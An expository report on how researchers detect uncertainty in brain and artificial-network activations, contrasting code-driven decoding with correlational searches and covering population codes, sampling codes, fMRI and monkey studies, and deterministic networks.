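# Decoding and correlational methods for finding uncertainty in neural network activations

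## What uncertainty is, and two ways of looking for it in activations

Neuroscientists, and more recently researchers studying artificial neural networks, ask whether the activity inside a brain or a network carries information about how uncertain an inference is, and in what form. Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, give the example of a hiker deciding whether to cross a steep slope. The hiker needs an estimate of the gradient and some idea of how good that estimate is, because a poor one is a reason to move closer and look again. Experiments on behaviour show that people and other animals take such uncertainty into account in perception, movement, memory and learning, but how neurons carry it is much less settled.

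Researchers look for uncertainty in activations, written r, which are the measured activity of neurons, or of the units of an artificial network, on one input. Most of what they look for in activations is a state of the world. To test whether a patch of visual cortex represents the tilt of a bar, for example, they can measure the bar and check whether the activity changes with its tilt. They can't check for uncertainty this way. Walker and colleagues define it as a property of an observer's belief about the world that measures the information the observer lacks, so two people looking at the same bar can be uncertain to different degrees. Researchers must therefore estimate uncertainty before they can search for it, and every way of estimating it requires assumptions.

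### A noisy picture of a tilted grating

For example, a viewer might have to report the tilt of a grating, a patch of parallel light and dark stripes, on a screen that adds random noise to its pixels. The tilt is the latent state, s, a feature of the world that the viewer can't access directly and has to infer. The picture is the input, I, and the activity it causes in the viewer's visual system is r. A generative model specifies the probabilities in this chain from s to I to r: how often each tilt occurs, how probable each picture is for a given tilt, and how probable each pattern of activity is for a given picture.

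Inference runs the chain backwards. Before the picture appears, the observer has a prior, p(s), the probability of each tilt on past experience alone. The picture then supplies a likelihood function, p(I | s), which gives the probability of this very picture under each tilt that might have produced it. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, p(s | I), the probability of each tilt once the observer has seen the picture:

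p(s | I) = p(I | s) p(s) / Σ p(I | s′) p(s′)

The sum runs over all candidate tilts s′ and only makes the probabilities add up to one. For a continuous range of tilts, it becomes an integral. An observer with no uncertainty would have a posterior with all its weight on a single tilt. *Representations of uncertainty* (Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel, 2021) describes how an observer uses the posterior to choose an action. The observer calculates the payoff of each action under every possible value of the latent state, averages those payoffs with the posterior as weights, and takes the action with the highest average.

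The likelihood function measures how well each possible tilt fits the one picture the viewer has. It varies over tilts while the picture stays the same, and its values need not add up to one. It is easy to confuse with the distribution of pictures, which comes from keeping the tilt fixed and drawing the grating many times with fresh noise.

Uncertainty depends on the observer's prior beliefs as well as the picture. Suppose that only tilts of 40 and 50 degrees occur, and that a certain noisy picture is three times as probable under 40 as under 50. An observer who thinks both tilts are equally common assigns a probability of 3/4 to 40 degrees and 1/4 to 50. Another observer, who has learned that 50 degrees occurs three times as often as 40, assigns 1/2 to each. The second observer is more uncertain, even though both saw the same picture, used the same likelihood function and applied Bayes'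 rule correctly.

The observer's generative model may also differ from the true one. The real process may be too complicated to invert, and observers may leave out variables or simplify the shapes of the distributions. For example, if noise scatters the apparent tilt around the real one in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, and all tilts are equally common, then the correct posterior also has a standard deviation of 4 degrees. An observer whose generative model assumes a standard deviation of 2 degrees for the noise will get a posterior half as wide and be overconfident, even though the calculation contains no mistake. People seem to make this kind of error with sounds, according to *Humans use underestimates of auditory spatial and temporal uncertainty for perceptual inference*.

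An ideal observer, by contrast, is purely theoretical. It has the true generative model and uses it to infer s optimally. Its uncertainty is a benchmark, and whether a given animal or network comes close to it is an empirical question. Walker and colleagues see identifying the generative models that observers assume as a major task for the field.

### Where uncertainty comes from

Uncertainty arises wherever different states of the world can lead to the same later state in the generative model. The Necker cube, a line drawing that fits two different solid cubes, is ambiguous even when printed sharply. Pixel noise makes the grating's tilt uncertain, because one noisy picture is compatible with a range of tilts. Ambiguity and pixel noise are external sources of uncertainty because they enter before the input reaches the observer.

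Uncertainty also comes from inside the observer, because neurons respond partly at random and processing can involve errors or shortcuts. The observer infers s from the neural response r, not from the image I, so the posterior p(s | r) is generally wider than p(s | I). In the bell-curve case with equally common tilts, the variances of independent sources add, so 3 degrees of uncertainty from the image and 4 from neural noise give √(3² + 4²) = 5 degrees.

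Uncertainty about the tilt also depends on the amount of evidence. At a fixed level of pixel noise, a picture with more pixels leaves less uncertainty, as does seeing several pictures instead of one. Uncertainty is greater if the tilt keeps changing, because few observations are relevant to its current value.

Chance also makes some pictures harder than others. Even if an experimenter holds the noise level constant for a hundred trials (a trial is one presentation with its response), the noise can hide the stripes in some pictures and let them stand out in others. Dehaene, Coen-Cagli and Pouget (2021), in *Investigating the representation of uncertainty in neuronal circuits*, call the uncertainty on a single trial momentary, as opposed to the average uncertainty over the trials of a condition. The experimenter can infer only the average from the noise setting, but the observer has to act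 on the momentary uncertainty.

### One number or a whole distribution

The posterior fully describes the observer's uncertainty, but researchers usually want a single number, and the common measures can rank the same posteriors differently. The standard deviation measures how far the candidate tilts typically lie from their mean. Entropy, H = −Σ p(s | I) log₂ p(s | I), measures in bits the uncertainty about which candidate is correct, regardless of how far apart the candidates are.

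If an observer gives a probability of one half each to tilts of 10 degrees and 14 degrees, the entropy is 1 bit and the standard deviation is 2 degrees. Replacing 14 with 80 leaves the entropy at 1 bit but raises the standard deviation to 35 degrees. The second observer would do much worse at setting a pointer close to the true tilt, but both would have an even chance of correctly naming which of two known gratings appeared.

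Entropy also applies to unordered outcomes, such as the possible answers to a question, for which a standard deviation has no meaning. Dehaene and colleagues mainly used the variance of the posterior (the square of the standard deviation) and repeated their analysis with entropy, which is less sensitive to small secondary peaks. The results agreed, though they need not in general.

Any such number leaves out some information. Meyniel, Sigman and Mainen (2015), in *Confidence as Bayesian Probability*, distinguish distributional confidence from summary confidence, where confidence is the inverse of uncertainty. Distributional confidence is implicit in a representation of a whole probability distribution, and no single neuron or number stands for it. Summary confidence is one number computed from that distribution. They call this computation readout and compare it to a statistician calculating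 a standard deviation from data. A summary takes much less wiring to send around the brain, and a person can report it on a rating scale, but it may not be enough for good decisions. If the loss from an error grows with the square of the error, the precision of the posterior (one divided by its variance) is all an observer needs to know about the posterior's spread. If errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other, precision only approximates what the observer needs to know.

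Meyniel and colleagues also argue that confidence is always confidence in something, and that much confusion comes from not saying what. If the viewer of the grating has to decide whether it leans clockwise or counter-clockwise of vertical, confidence in that decision is the total posterior probability on the chosen side. A bell-shaped posterior centred 2 degrees clockwise, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, puts 84 per cent on the clockwise side. One centred 20 degrees clockwise, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, puts 98 per cent there. The viewer in the second case is five times as uncertain about the tilt but more confident in the decision. A researcher who used ratings of confidence in the decision to measure uncertainty about the tilt would therefore rank the two cases in the wrong order.

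It is an open question whether brains work with full distributions, summaries, or both, and activations do not always settle it. *A non-monotonic code for event probability in the human brain* reports a search for representations of the probability of an event in sequences of two outcomes, A and B. Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 for A give opposite predictions but the same entropy, about 0.72 bits. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a model in which activity follows the probability itself explained the data better than one in which it follows entropy. In parietal and precentral regions, either model could explain the data, so some of what looked like a representation of probability may have been a representation of entropy, a scalar summary of the distribution.

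The activations may also contain no representation of uncertainty. Koblinger and colleagues point out that the best action is ultimately a function of the input, so a system could learn to map inputs directly to actions without ever computing a posterior. Such a system is less flexible, because it has to relearn the mapping if the payoffs change, whereas a system that computes a posterior can keep that computation and change only the step that selects the action. Sensible behaviour under uncertainty therefore doesn't prove that the activations represent uncertainty, and researchers have to examine the activations to find out.

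### Three estimates of uncertainty

Researchers can estimate uncertainty from the input, behaviour or activations. Walker and colleagues write these estimates as u(I), u(b) and u(r).

For u(I), some researchers calculate the uncertainty of an ideal observer, as is usually done when the relation between input and uncertainty is complicated, such as in learning from a sequence of events. Others use a rough indicator, such as the contrast, pixel noise or tilt of a grating. Low contrast and heavy pixel noise make a grating harder to judge, and people are less certain about oblique tilts than about horizontal and vertical ones. However, u(I) covers only external sources of uncertainty. In the example with 3 degrees from the picture and 4 from the neurons, even a perfect calculation from the input would give 3 degrees, but the observer's posterior should have 5.

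For u(b), researchers ask participants to rate their uncertainty, or infer it from the behaviour of people and animals, such as how quickly they respond, how long they will wait for a reward, or how much their answers scatter. In an opt-out task, the animal can decline to answer and take a smaller but certain reward. Meyniel and colleagues explain that if the certain reward is worth 60 per cent of the reward for a right answer, and a wrong answer earns nothing, an animal that maximises its expected reward opts out when its confidence is below 60 per cent. An animal that dislikes risk will opt out at higher confidence, so the estimate of its confidence will be too low. Ratings can also be inaccurate, because people may have limited access to their own uncertainty and other processes may affect the rating before they give it. Unlike u(I), however, u(b) reflects internal noise.

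To compute u(r), a researcher infers a posterior p(s | r) from the activations on a single trial and measures its spread. *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference on parietal magnitude representations* is a recent example. The researchers fitted a model of how brain responses vary with the number a participant sees, then inverted it to obtain a posterior over numbers from each trial's brain scan. They took the posterior's standard deviation as neural uncertainty. In one set of scans, this standard deviation correlated at 0.33 with the actual error of the decoded number, so the decoded number tended to be further off when the posterior was wider. Such an estimate can include uncertainty from both external and internal sources, but it depends on the model that links number to activity. A different model applied to the same scans could give a different uncertainty.

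### With or without a code for the latent state

A code is a rule by which activations represent a latent state s or a distribution over it. Walker and colleagues call a study of uncertainty code-driven if the researcher uses assumptions about the code for s to relate the activations to uncertainty about s, and correlational otherwise. The classification does not depend on the recording technique, the species or whether the study uses a mathematical model.

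Their model case of the correlational approach is an imaging study by Vilares and colleagues. Participants saw clouds of dots, some tight and some widely spread, and reported the centre of the underlying distribution. The experimenters used the spread as u(I) and tested it against the signal in every voxel (a small volume element of a scan) in the brain. They found that activity in the early visual cortex increased with the spread. They did not need to know how the brain represents the location of the centre.

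A study by Geurts and colleagues using low-contrast gratings is an example of the code-driven approach. They started with a model of how each voxel's activity depends on orientation and varies from trial to trial. They fitted the model to the scans, inverted it with Bayes' rule, and took the standard deviation of the resulting posterior as u(r). They used u(b), the uncertainty that participants had reported, only after computing u(r), and found that u(b) increased with u(r).

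Both studies use an outside estimate of uncertainty. The correlational approach uses it to guide the search, whereas the code-driven approach uses it to test a readout that the researcher has already made. Researchers who compute a correlation also make an assumption, usually for convenience, that activity rises or falls in a straight line with uncertainty. This assumption is about the code for uncertainty, not the code for s. A correlational search can find activity that follows uncertainty about the tilt in a region that carries no information about the tilt itself, which the code-driven approach in its present form cannot do because it derives the uncertainty from a representation of the tilt.

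Published studies do not always make clear which is which. *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* (2024) notes that researchers sometimes leave their assumptions implicit and rarely compare several codes directly.

Dehaene and colleagues had made a similar distinction two years earlier, between "Bayesian decoding" and a "correlational approach". In their Bayesian decoding, the experimenter takes the position of a brain area that receives the activity of a population of neurons and has to recover the posterior from it. Their correlational approach is narrower than that of Walker and colleagues. The experimenter varies how informative the stimulus is and measures specific features of the response, averaged over trials, such as the width or height of a neuron's tuning curve, which shows its average response to each value of the stimulus.

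The two definitions sort some studies differently. Suppose a researcher fits a model that predicts participants' trial-by-trial ratings of uncertainty from the activity of a whole brain region. Walker and colleagues would call this study correlational because it assumes no code for s. But it uses neither a single feature nor an average over trials, so an objection to averaged features, such as the one Dehaene and colleagues raise from a model of sound localisation in owls, does not automatically apply to it. The definitions disagree in the other direction about studies built on the hypothesis that activity at each moment is a sample from the posterior. Dehaene and colleagues include the variance of such activity among the features that a correlational study might examine, whereas Walker and colleagues class these studies as code-driven because the hypothesis is itself a code for s. From here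 on, this report uses Dehaene and colleagues' terms, decoding approach and correlational approach, but divides studies between them as Walker and colleagues do.

### What "decoding" means to different researchers

The name "decoding approach" can mislead, because in data analysis and machine learning a decoder is any model that predicts some quantity from activations. *Neural Encoding and Decoding at Scale* uses the word in this sense and includes linear regression and deep networks among decoding methods. A small model fitted to activations to make such predictions is also called a probe.

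In that sense, many correlational studies decode. In *Dynamic coding and sequential integration of multiple reward attributes by primate amygdala neurons*, for example, a classifier distinguished high from low risk with high accuracy from the activity of amygdala neurons, once the animals had seen both the probability and the size of a reward. Risk here is uncertainty about an outcome, and the cues determined its value. This can rightly be called decoding, but it still belongs to the correlational approach, because the classifier learned to match an outside estimate, u(I), and needed no assumption about how neurons encode a latent state.

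Logistic regression can serve either approach. This standard classifier fits a weight for each unit's activity and turns the weighted sums into probabilities. In the decoding approach, a researcher trains it on the true tilt of each grating. On a new trial it then gives a probability for every tilt, and the researcher takes the spread of those probabilities as u(r). Dehaene and colleagues note that this use assumes a particular code, in which a weighted sum of the activations gives the logarithm of the posterior. In the correlational approach, the researcher instead trains the classifier on the labels "little noise" and "much noise", which requires no assumption about how activations represent tilt.

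In theoretical neuroscience, an encoding model is p(r | s), the probability of the activations r given the latent state s, and a decoding model is p(s | r). Bayes' rule combines an encoding model with a prior over s to give a decoding model. The decoding approach often derives its decoder this way, so the decoder is only as good as the encoding model. *Modelling the neural code in large populations of correlated neurons* observes that a true encoding model would give an optimal decoder, but that models trained directly to predict the stimulus often do better in practice. This suggests that the encoding models miss something about the activity.

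*Bayesian encoding & decoding as distinct perspectives on neural coding* (Lange, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of theories of the brain. "Bayesian decoding" theories describe how neural circuits could recover information about the world from sensory activity, while "Bayesian encoding" theories describe how circuits could carry out inference in an internal model. Walker and colleagues associate codes that consist of samples with Bayesian encoding. A study that measures uncertainty as the spread of such samples therefore uses the decoding approach to test a theory of Bayesian encoding.

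## Decoding with an assumed code

The decoding approach follows the same steps for spikes, brain scans and the units of an artificial network. The researcher chooses s, for example the tilt of a grating, and records r while showing many gratings. The researcher then specifies p(r | s), the probability of each pattern of activity given each tilt, by describing the average response to each tilt and how responses scatter around it. Some researchers take both from theory, while others fit them to part of the data and keep the rest for decoding. On a new trial, the researcher inserts the observed pattern into p(r | s) and varies s, which gives a likelihood function over tilts. Combining this likelihood with a prior using Bayes' rule gives the posterior p(s | r). Researchers typically assume a flat prior, according to Walker and colleagues. The standard deviation of the posterior is u(r).

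The calculation always returns some width, whether or not the brain uses it. *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* gives the retina as an extreme case. Anyone can apply Bayes' rule to its activity and obtain probabilities, but the activity doesn't represent them unless the brain uses it in some way. Researchers therefore compare u(r) with an estimate that wasn't used in the decoding. To compare it with u(I), they can lower the contrast of the grating and check that u(r) grows. To compare it with u(b), they can check that people give more scattered or less confident answers on trials with a large u(r).

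### A posterior from spike counts

Ma and colleagues proposed the standard example of an assumed code in 2006, under the name of probabilistic population code. Each neuron i has a preferred tilt, sᵢ, at which it fires most. Its average spike count falls off on either side in a bell curve:

fᵢ(s) = g exp(−(s − sᵢ)² / 2w²)

Here g is the average count at the preferred tilt and w is the tuning width. The actual count, rᵢ, varies from trial to trial. In the simplest version it follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events and has a variance equal to its mean. If the neurons also vary independently of each other for a given tilt, the probability of the whole pattern is the product of the probabilities for the single neurons:

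p(r | s) = Π fᵢ(s)^rᵢ exp(−fᵢ(s)) / rᵢ!

Taking logarithms turns the product into sums:

log p(r | s) = Σ rᵢ log fᵢ(s) − Σ fᵢ(s) − Σ log rᵢ!

The last sum does not depend on s. The middle sum is the expected total spike count for a tilt of s, which is nearly the same for every tilt if the preferred tilts cover the range evenly. Only the first sum then varies much with s, and it weights each neuron's spike count by log fᵢ(s). Because the log likelihood is a weighted sum of the activations, this is a linear probabilistic population code.

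Inserting the bell curve for fᵢ(s) gives

log p(r | s) = −Σ rᵢ (s − sᵢ)² / 2w² + constant

This is a quadratic function of s, so the likelihood function is itself a bell curve. Write R for the total spike count, Σ rᵢ. Completing the square then gives the posterior under a flat prior:

mean = Σ rᵢ sᵢ / R

variance = w² / R

The estimate is the average of the preferred tilts, with each neuron counted once for every spike it fires. The variance is the squared tuning width divided by the total spike count.

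For example, a population of neurons might have a tuning width of 20 degrees and preferred tilts that are 20 degrees apart. On one trial, the neurons preferring −20, 0 and 20 degrees fire 4, 8 and 8 spikes, and the others fire none. The total is 20 spikes, so the estimate is (4 × −20 + 8 × 0 + 8 × 20) / 20 = 4 degrees. The variance is 400 / 20 = 20, so the standard deviation is 4.5 degrees.

In this code, only the total spike count affects the width of the posterior, and the posterior need not have the same shape as the activity across neurons. If the neuron preferring −20 degrees had fired 8 spikes, the one preferring 20 degrees had fired 12, and the one in between had been silent, the activity would have had two separate peaks, but the posterior would still have been the same single bell curve centred on 4 degrees.

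A higher contrast raises g, so the neurons fire more and the posterior narrows. In the derivation above, the precision (one divided by the variance) is proportional to the spike count, so uncertainty falls as the spike count rises. Walker and colleagues instead describe uncertainty under this code as proportional to average activity.

The width also varies between trials at the same contrast, because the total spike count is random. If the average total is 20 spikes, totals of 16 and 25 are both ordinary, and they give standard deviations of 5 and 4 degrees. If the model is true, estimates based on 16 spikes do scatter around the real tilt with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and estimates based on 25 spikes with a standard deviation of 4. This is how decoding estimates the uncertainty on a single trial, which can't be determined from the contrast setting.

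Ma and colleagues were interested in the code because it makes some inferences easy for neurons. When two populations with the same tuning respond to independent evidence about the same tilt, combining the evidence correctly means multiplying their likelihood functions, or equivalently adding the logarithms. Since the logarithms are weighted sums of spike counts, a third population only has to add up the spikes. For example, if a second population fires 20 spikes with an estimate of 10 degrees, adding its counts to those of the first gives 40 spikes, an estimate of 7 degrees and a standard deviation of 3.2 degrees, the same result as Bayes' rule.

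Poisson noise is only one of the family of distributions that produce a linear code, and a researcher who assumes a different noise model will decode a different width from the same 20 spikes.

### Uncertainty as the spread of samples

Under the Poisson code, a single pattern of activity specifies the whole posterior, and variation between responses to the same picture is noise that the decoder must allow for. A sampling code instead uses this variation to represent uncertainty, with each pattern representing one candidate interpretation of the picture.

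Orbán, Berkes and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex*, worked out such a code for the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex to process images. Their latent state is not the tilt of a grating. They assume that the brain explains each small patch of an image as a sum of edge-like features with different orientations:

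image = contrast × Σ (intensityᵢ × featureᵢ) + noise

V1's task is to infer the intensities. Each neuron corresponds to one feature, and its membrane potential (the voltage across the cell membrane) at any moment is a value of that feature's intensity, drawn at random from the posterior. Over time, each combination of intensities occurs in proportion to its posterior probability. The researcher can measure u(r) as the standard deviation of the potential over time or over repeated presentations of the same picture.

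This takes more data than the Poisson code does. Orbán and colleagues treat potentials about 20 milliseconds apart as independent samples, so half a second yields 25 of them. A standard deviation calculated from 25 samples of a bell curve is typically off by about 14 per cent.

The model predicts how variability should depend on the stimulus. A blank screen carries no information about the features, so the posterior equals the prior and the potentials should vary widely. Under the model, spontaneous activity therefore consists of samples from the prior. Raising the contrast should reduce the variability, whereas turning the grating should mostly change the average response, because tilt hardly affects how informative the image is. Earlier recordings from anaesthetised cats agreed with both predictions. Orbán and colleagues also reanalysed recordings from awake macaques and found that the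 variance of the spike count, relative to its mean, fell as contrast rose, even after they matched average firing rates. They had set most of the model's parameters from natural image statistics and tuned only three to neural data, so they had little room to fit the model to the results. *Neuronal variability reflects probabilistic inference tuned to natural image statistics* (Festa, Aschner and colleagues, 2021) followed this up with recordings from macaque V1 and again found that the variability fitted inference based on natural images.

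These are mostly comparisons with u(I), the uncertainty an optimal observer would compute from the image. Walker and colleagues note that studies of sampling codes currently assume that internal noise is negligible and that the spread of the activity matches this uncertainty, and that they seldom test whether the spread is related to behaviour. The theory predicts that variability falls as contrast rises, but observing this doesn't show that the animal uses the variability to judge how reliable its vision is.

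The two codes can also describe the same neural responses. In *A probabilistic population code based on neural samples*, Shivkumar proved that if V1 responses are samples of feature intensities in a linear model of the image with Gaussian noise, they also form a linear probabilistic population code for orientation. Both descriptions can hold because the samples represent feature intensities, while the population code represents a variable the experimenter chose. Successfully decoding orientation with a linear code therefore doesn't rule out sampling, and distinguishing the two requires experiments designed for that purpose.

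### Uncertainty in averages

Sahani and Dayan proposed distributed distributional codes in 2003. In these codes, each neuron's activity is the average of some fixed function of the latent state, taken over the posterior:

rᵢ = Σ p(s | I) φᵢ(s)

Two neurons can carry uncertainty this way if, for example, one uses the function φ₁(s) = s and the other uses φ₂(s) = s². If the posterior gives tilts of 10 and 14 degrees a probability of one half each, the first neuron's activity is 12 and the second's is (100 + 196) / 2 = 148. The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, here 148 − 12² = 4, so the researcher recovers a standard deviation of 2 degrees.

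Real neurons would more plausibly use bell-shaped functions of the tilt. If a weighted sum of those functions approximates s², the same weighted sum of the activities approximates the average of s², and the rest of the calculation is the same as before.

In this code, activity is a linear function of the posterior, whereas in the linear population code, the logarithm of the posterior is a linear function of activity. Averaging the activities of two populations in this code therefore produces a mixture of their two distributions, which is useful when either of two situations might hold. Adding spikes in the linear population code multiplies the distributions, which is useful for combining independent evidence. Experimenters have so far given less attention to codes outside the population and sampling families.

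### Decoders learned from data

With enough recordings, a researcher can train a deep network to learn the relation between activity and tilt without assuming much about its form. The network takes r as input and outputs a probability for every tilt. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the average over trials of minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the true tilt.

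Minimising this loss produces sensible uncertainties, even though the researcher never provides them as targets, because the correct posterior gives the lowest possible average loss. For example, a certain pattern of activity might occur with a tilt of 40 degrees three times out of four and with 50 degrees the rest of the time. A network that responds to this pattern with probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 has an average loss of 0.81 bits. If it gave 99 per cent to 40 degrees and 1 per cent to 50 degrees, its most probable tilt would be correct just as often, but its average loss would be 1.67 bits because of the heavy penalty whenever the tilt was 50 degrees.

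This works only to the extent that the network is flexible enough and is trained on enough trials. A network that has memorised a small set of recordings will be overconfident on new ones, so researchers with less data restrict the shape of the likelihood function in advance. Even a learned decoder rests on assumptions, because the researcher chooses which latent state to decode and the mix of tilts in the training trials acts as a prior.

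### Tilt and confidence in human visual cortex

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen rather than spike counts, and each voxel pools many neurons with different preferred orientations. Van Bergen and colleagues (2015) therefore needed a different p(r | s) to decode uncertainty from the early visual cortex of human volunteers. They described each voxel's average response as a weighted sum of a few idealised orientation channels and estimated the weights by regression. They modelled the noise as a multivariate Gaussian and fitted it to the residuals, the part of the signal that the regression left unexplained.

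Much of the work went into modeling the noise that voxels share. If 100 voxels carry equally good information about the tilt and their noise is independent, pooling them reduces the standard deviation of the estimate by a factor of ten. If they all share the same noise, pooling does not reduce the standard deviation at all. In that case, a model that treated the noise as independent would produce a posterior ten times too narrow.

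The participants viewed gratings and reported their tilt, and the researchers decoded a posterior from each trial's scan. The posteriors were wider for oblique tilts than for tilts close to horizontal or vertical, matching people's own uncertainty. A single report has no spread, so the researchers compared groups of trials with different decoded widths and found that reports scattered more where the decoded posterior was wider. In a follow-up, the same research group found that the decoded width also predicted how strongly a report depended on what the participant had seen just before. This makes sense if people rely more on recent experience when the current evidence is poor.

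Geurts, Cooke and colleagues (2022), in *Subjective confidence reflects representation of Bayesian probability in cortex*, applied this method to the feeling of confidence instead of the scatter of reports, in the experiment with low-contrast gratings described earlier. They added no noise to the pictures, so much of the variation in confidence had to come from the participants. They tested the predictions of several computational models of confidence, including a Bayesian one in which confidence depends on a probability distribution represented in the cortex, and found that confidence varied with the shape of the decoded distribution.

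Geurts and colleagues fixed the region, the code and the measure of width before looking at the confidence ratings, so they had only one chance to find the predicted relation. This is a stricter test than searching the whole brain for activity related to reported uncertainty, which, as Walker and colleagues point out, succeeds if any one of many regions shows the relation.

Other studies have used the same kind of decoder but changed the uncertainty in other ways. In *Contrast-related uncertainty is represented probabilistically in visual cortical activity*, a conference report, participants saw gratings at contrasts of 1, 5 and 10 per cent. The decoded posteriors were reliably wider at lower contrast, and these changes also predicted participants' behaviour. This correlation is expected if the decoder works, but it is weak evidence that the decoded width is the uncertainty people act on,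 because contrast affects much else in the visual cortex.

### Monkeys that had to use their uncertainty

In 2020, Edgar Walker, the first author of the 2023 review, published an experiment with different collaborators in which two monkeys did a task that depends on uncertainty. They saw a grating and judged which of two classes it belonged to. Both classes were centred on the same tilt, but one had a narrow spread of tilts and the other a wide spread. A monkey should therefore choose the narrow class if the grating is close to the central tilt and the wide class if it is far away.

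The distance from the centre at which the monkey should switch to the wide class depends on its uncertainty. If the classes have standard deviations of 3 and 15 degrees and are equally common and equally well rewarded, an ideal observer whose likelihood function has a standard deviation of 2 degrees should choose the wide class when the function peaks more than about 6 degrees from the centre. With a standard deviation of 10 degrees, the threshold rises to about 13 degrees, because even a grating from the narrow class will often look well off centre. A peak 8 degrees from the centre should therefore lead the observer to choose the wide class in the first case and the narrow class in the second.

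The researchers used electrodes to record spikes from a population of neurons in the monkeys' V1, then trained a deep network to turn each trial's activity into a likelihood function over tilts. Its training data included the true tilts but not the monkeys' choices. The researchers then used the likelihood functions in a model of the decision and measured how well the model predicted those choices.

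Any decoder that recovers the tilt will predict many of the choices, since the monkeys mostly respond to the tilt, so good predictions alone would have shown little about uncertainty. The researchers therefore trained a second decoder whose likelihood function could move along the range of tilts but kept the same shape on every trial, so that its uncertainty did not vary. The first decoder, whose likelihood function could also change shape, predicted the choices better. This is evidence that the shape of the likelihood function, as well as its position, was relevant to the monkeys' choices.

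The shape could still have merely reflected the contrast. To test this, the researchers swapped the shapes of the likelihood functions between trials with matching tilts and contrasts, while keeping each function's position the same. The predictions became worse, which implies that the shapes carried information beyond the stimulus.

### Why a constant stimulus makes the best test

When the picture changes from trial to trial, u(r) can correlate with behaviour even if the brain does not represent uncertainty. Lower contrast weakens the response of the visual cortex, which widens the decoded posterior. Lower contrast also makes people hesitate, perhaps because they have learned that faint pictures are difficult. The decoded width and the hesitation would then be correlated because both depend on contrast.

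This explanation doesn't apply when the picture stays the same. Any remaining variation in u(r) comes from inside the observer, so if it still predicts the scatter of reports, the level of confidence or the choice of class, no feature of the picture can be responsible. This is the strongest test available to the decoding approach, which suits it well because it produces a separate u(r) for every trial. An estimate from the picture, u(I), stays constant when the picture does, so it can't correlate with behaviour.

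*Motion direction is represented as a bimodal probability distribution* reports a closely related test in human participants. Decoded uncertainty still predicted the variability of reports after a regression model removed the effects of oblique directions and of differences between participants (coefficient 5.93, 95 per cent interval 1.98 to 9.96). The Bayes factor was 157, meaning the data were 157 times as probable with the effect as without it. Average scan signal strength, head movements and eye position could not explain the result. However, regression is a weaker control than repeating one stimulus, because it removes only the stimulus effects included in the model.

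Even if the picture is exactly the same on every trial, a correlation could have other explanations, such as drifting attention. A lapse of attention could widen the decoded posterior by weakening the response in the visual cortex, and could independently make the answer less accurate. Walker and colleagues accept that this concern remains. A lapse might also cause real uncertainty, which the observer then represents and takes into account, and a correlation isn't enough to distinguish these two cases.

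### Networks without noise

Most artificial networks have no counterpart to the random firing of neurons. Once training is over, the same input produces the same activations every time. This changes what p(r | s) means, as can be seen by writing it as a sum over all pictures I that could show a given tilt:

p(r | s) = Σ p(r | I) p(I | s)

In a brain, both factors have a spread, because pictures with the same tilt can differ and the same picture can evoke different activity. In a deterministic network, each picture produces exactly one pattern of activations, so all the spread in p(r | s) comes from p(I | s). Pictures with the same tilt differ in pixel noise and in nuisance features such as brightness or position.

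If a researcher shows the network only sharp gratings that differ only in tilt, each tilt produces a single pattern. If no two tilts produce the same pattern, the correct posterior puts all its weight on one tilt, and the decoded uncertainty is zero. This holds even if the patterns differ only in the eighth decimal place. A researcher who fits a linear decoder with Gaussian noise to these activations will still get a positive width, but this width only measures how badly a straight line fits the network's responses.

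With more varied pictures, the decoded uncertainty is no longer zero, but its size depends on how much the pictures vary. Consider a unit whose activation equals the tilt plus an error that depends on the picture's brightness. In one set of pictures, the brightness varies a little and the error has a standard deviation of 3 degrees. In another set, the brightness varies more and the error has a standard deviation of 6 degrees. Both sets contain the same picture, which gives an activation of 40. A researcher who assumes a flat prior and bell-curve errors centred on zero will decode 40 degrees from that activation, with an uncertainty of 3 degrees using the first set and 6 degrees using the second, even though the network, picture and activation are the same.

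The choice of inputs also affects the prior. Kuo and Walker (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Optimizing Experimental Design to Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes*, analysed a decoder that learns posteriors from activity carrying only a likelihood function, in an experiment with two contexts that have different priors. Since the activity doesn't reveal the context, the decoder can do no better than use the average of the two priors, weighted by how often each context occurs. For example, the contexts might be equally common, with probabilities of 0.9 for a tilt of 40 degrees and 0.1 for 50 degrees in one context, and the reverse in the other. If a picture fits both tilts equally well, the correct posterior has an entropy of 0.47 bits in either context, but the decoder gives each tilt a probability of one half, which is an entropy of 1 bit. Kuo and Walker were writing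 about neurons, but the calculation doesn't depend on where the activity comes from, so it also applies to a decoder trained on a network's activations over a mixed set of inputs.

Determinism also rules out the test with a constant stimulus. If a network receives the same picture a hundred times, its activations, the decoded width and its output probabilities are the same each time, so there is no variation to relate to behaviour. A researcher can keep the tilt and contrast constant and draw fresh pixel noise for each picture, but some feature of the noise might then affect both the decoded width and the network's answer. Adding random noise to the activations creates variation for a single picture, but the decoded uncertainty then depends on how much noise the researcher adds.

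One option is to draw the inputs from the network's training distribution, so that the decoded posterior at least refers to the conditions under which the network learned its responses. Some networks already contain a decoder fitted this way. The output layer of a language model, for example, learns to give probabilities for the next token by minimising a cross-entropy loss on the training data. When a researcher fits a decoder afterwards, the set of inputs is part of the assumed generative model, just as the noise distribution is in a study of neurons, and the decoded uncertainty has no definite meaning unless that set is specified.

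## Searching for correlates, and the tests a correlate must pass

A correlational study starts from a proxy for uncertainty, either u(I) or u(b), and looks for activations that vary with it. In brain imaging, this usually means fitting the same regression to every voxel:

r = β₀ + β₁u + β₂z + error

Here r is the voxel's activity over the experiment, u is the proxy, and z is anything else that might drive the voxel, such as pressing a button. The voxel is a correlate of uncertainty if β₁ differs reliably from zero. Researchers can also do the reverse and train a probe to predict u from many activations at once. This may pick up a signal too weak to show in any single voxel or unit.

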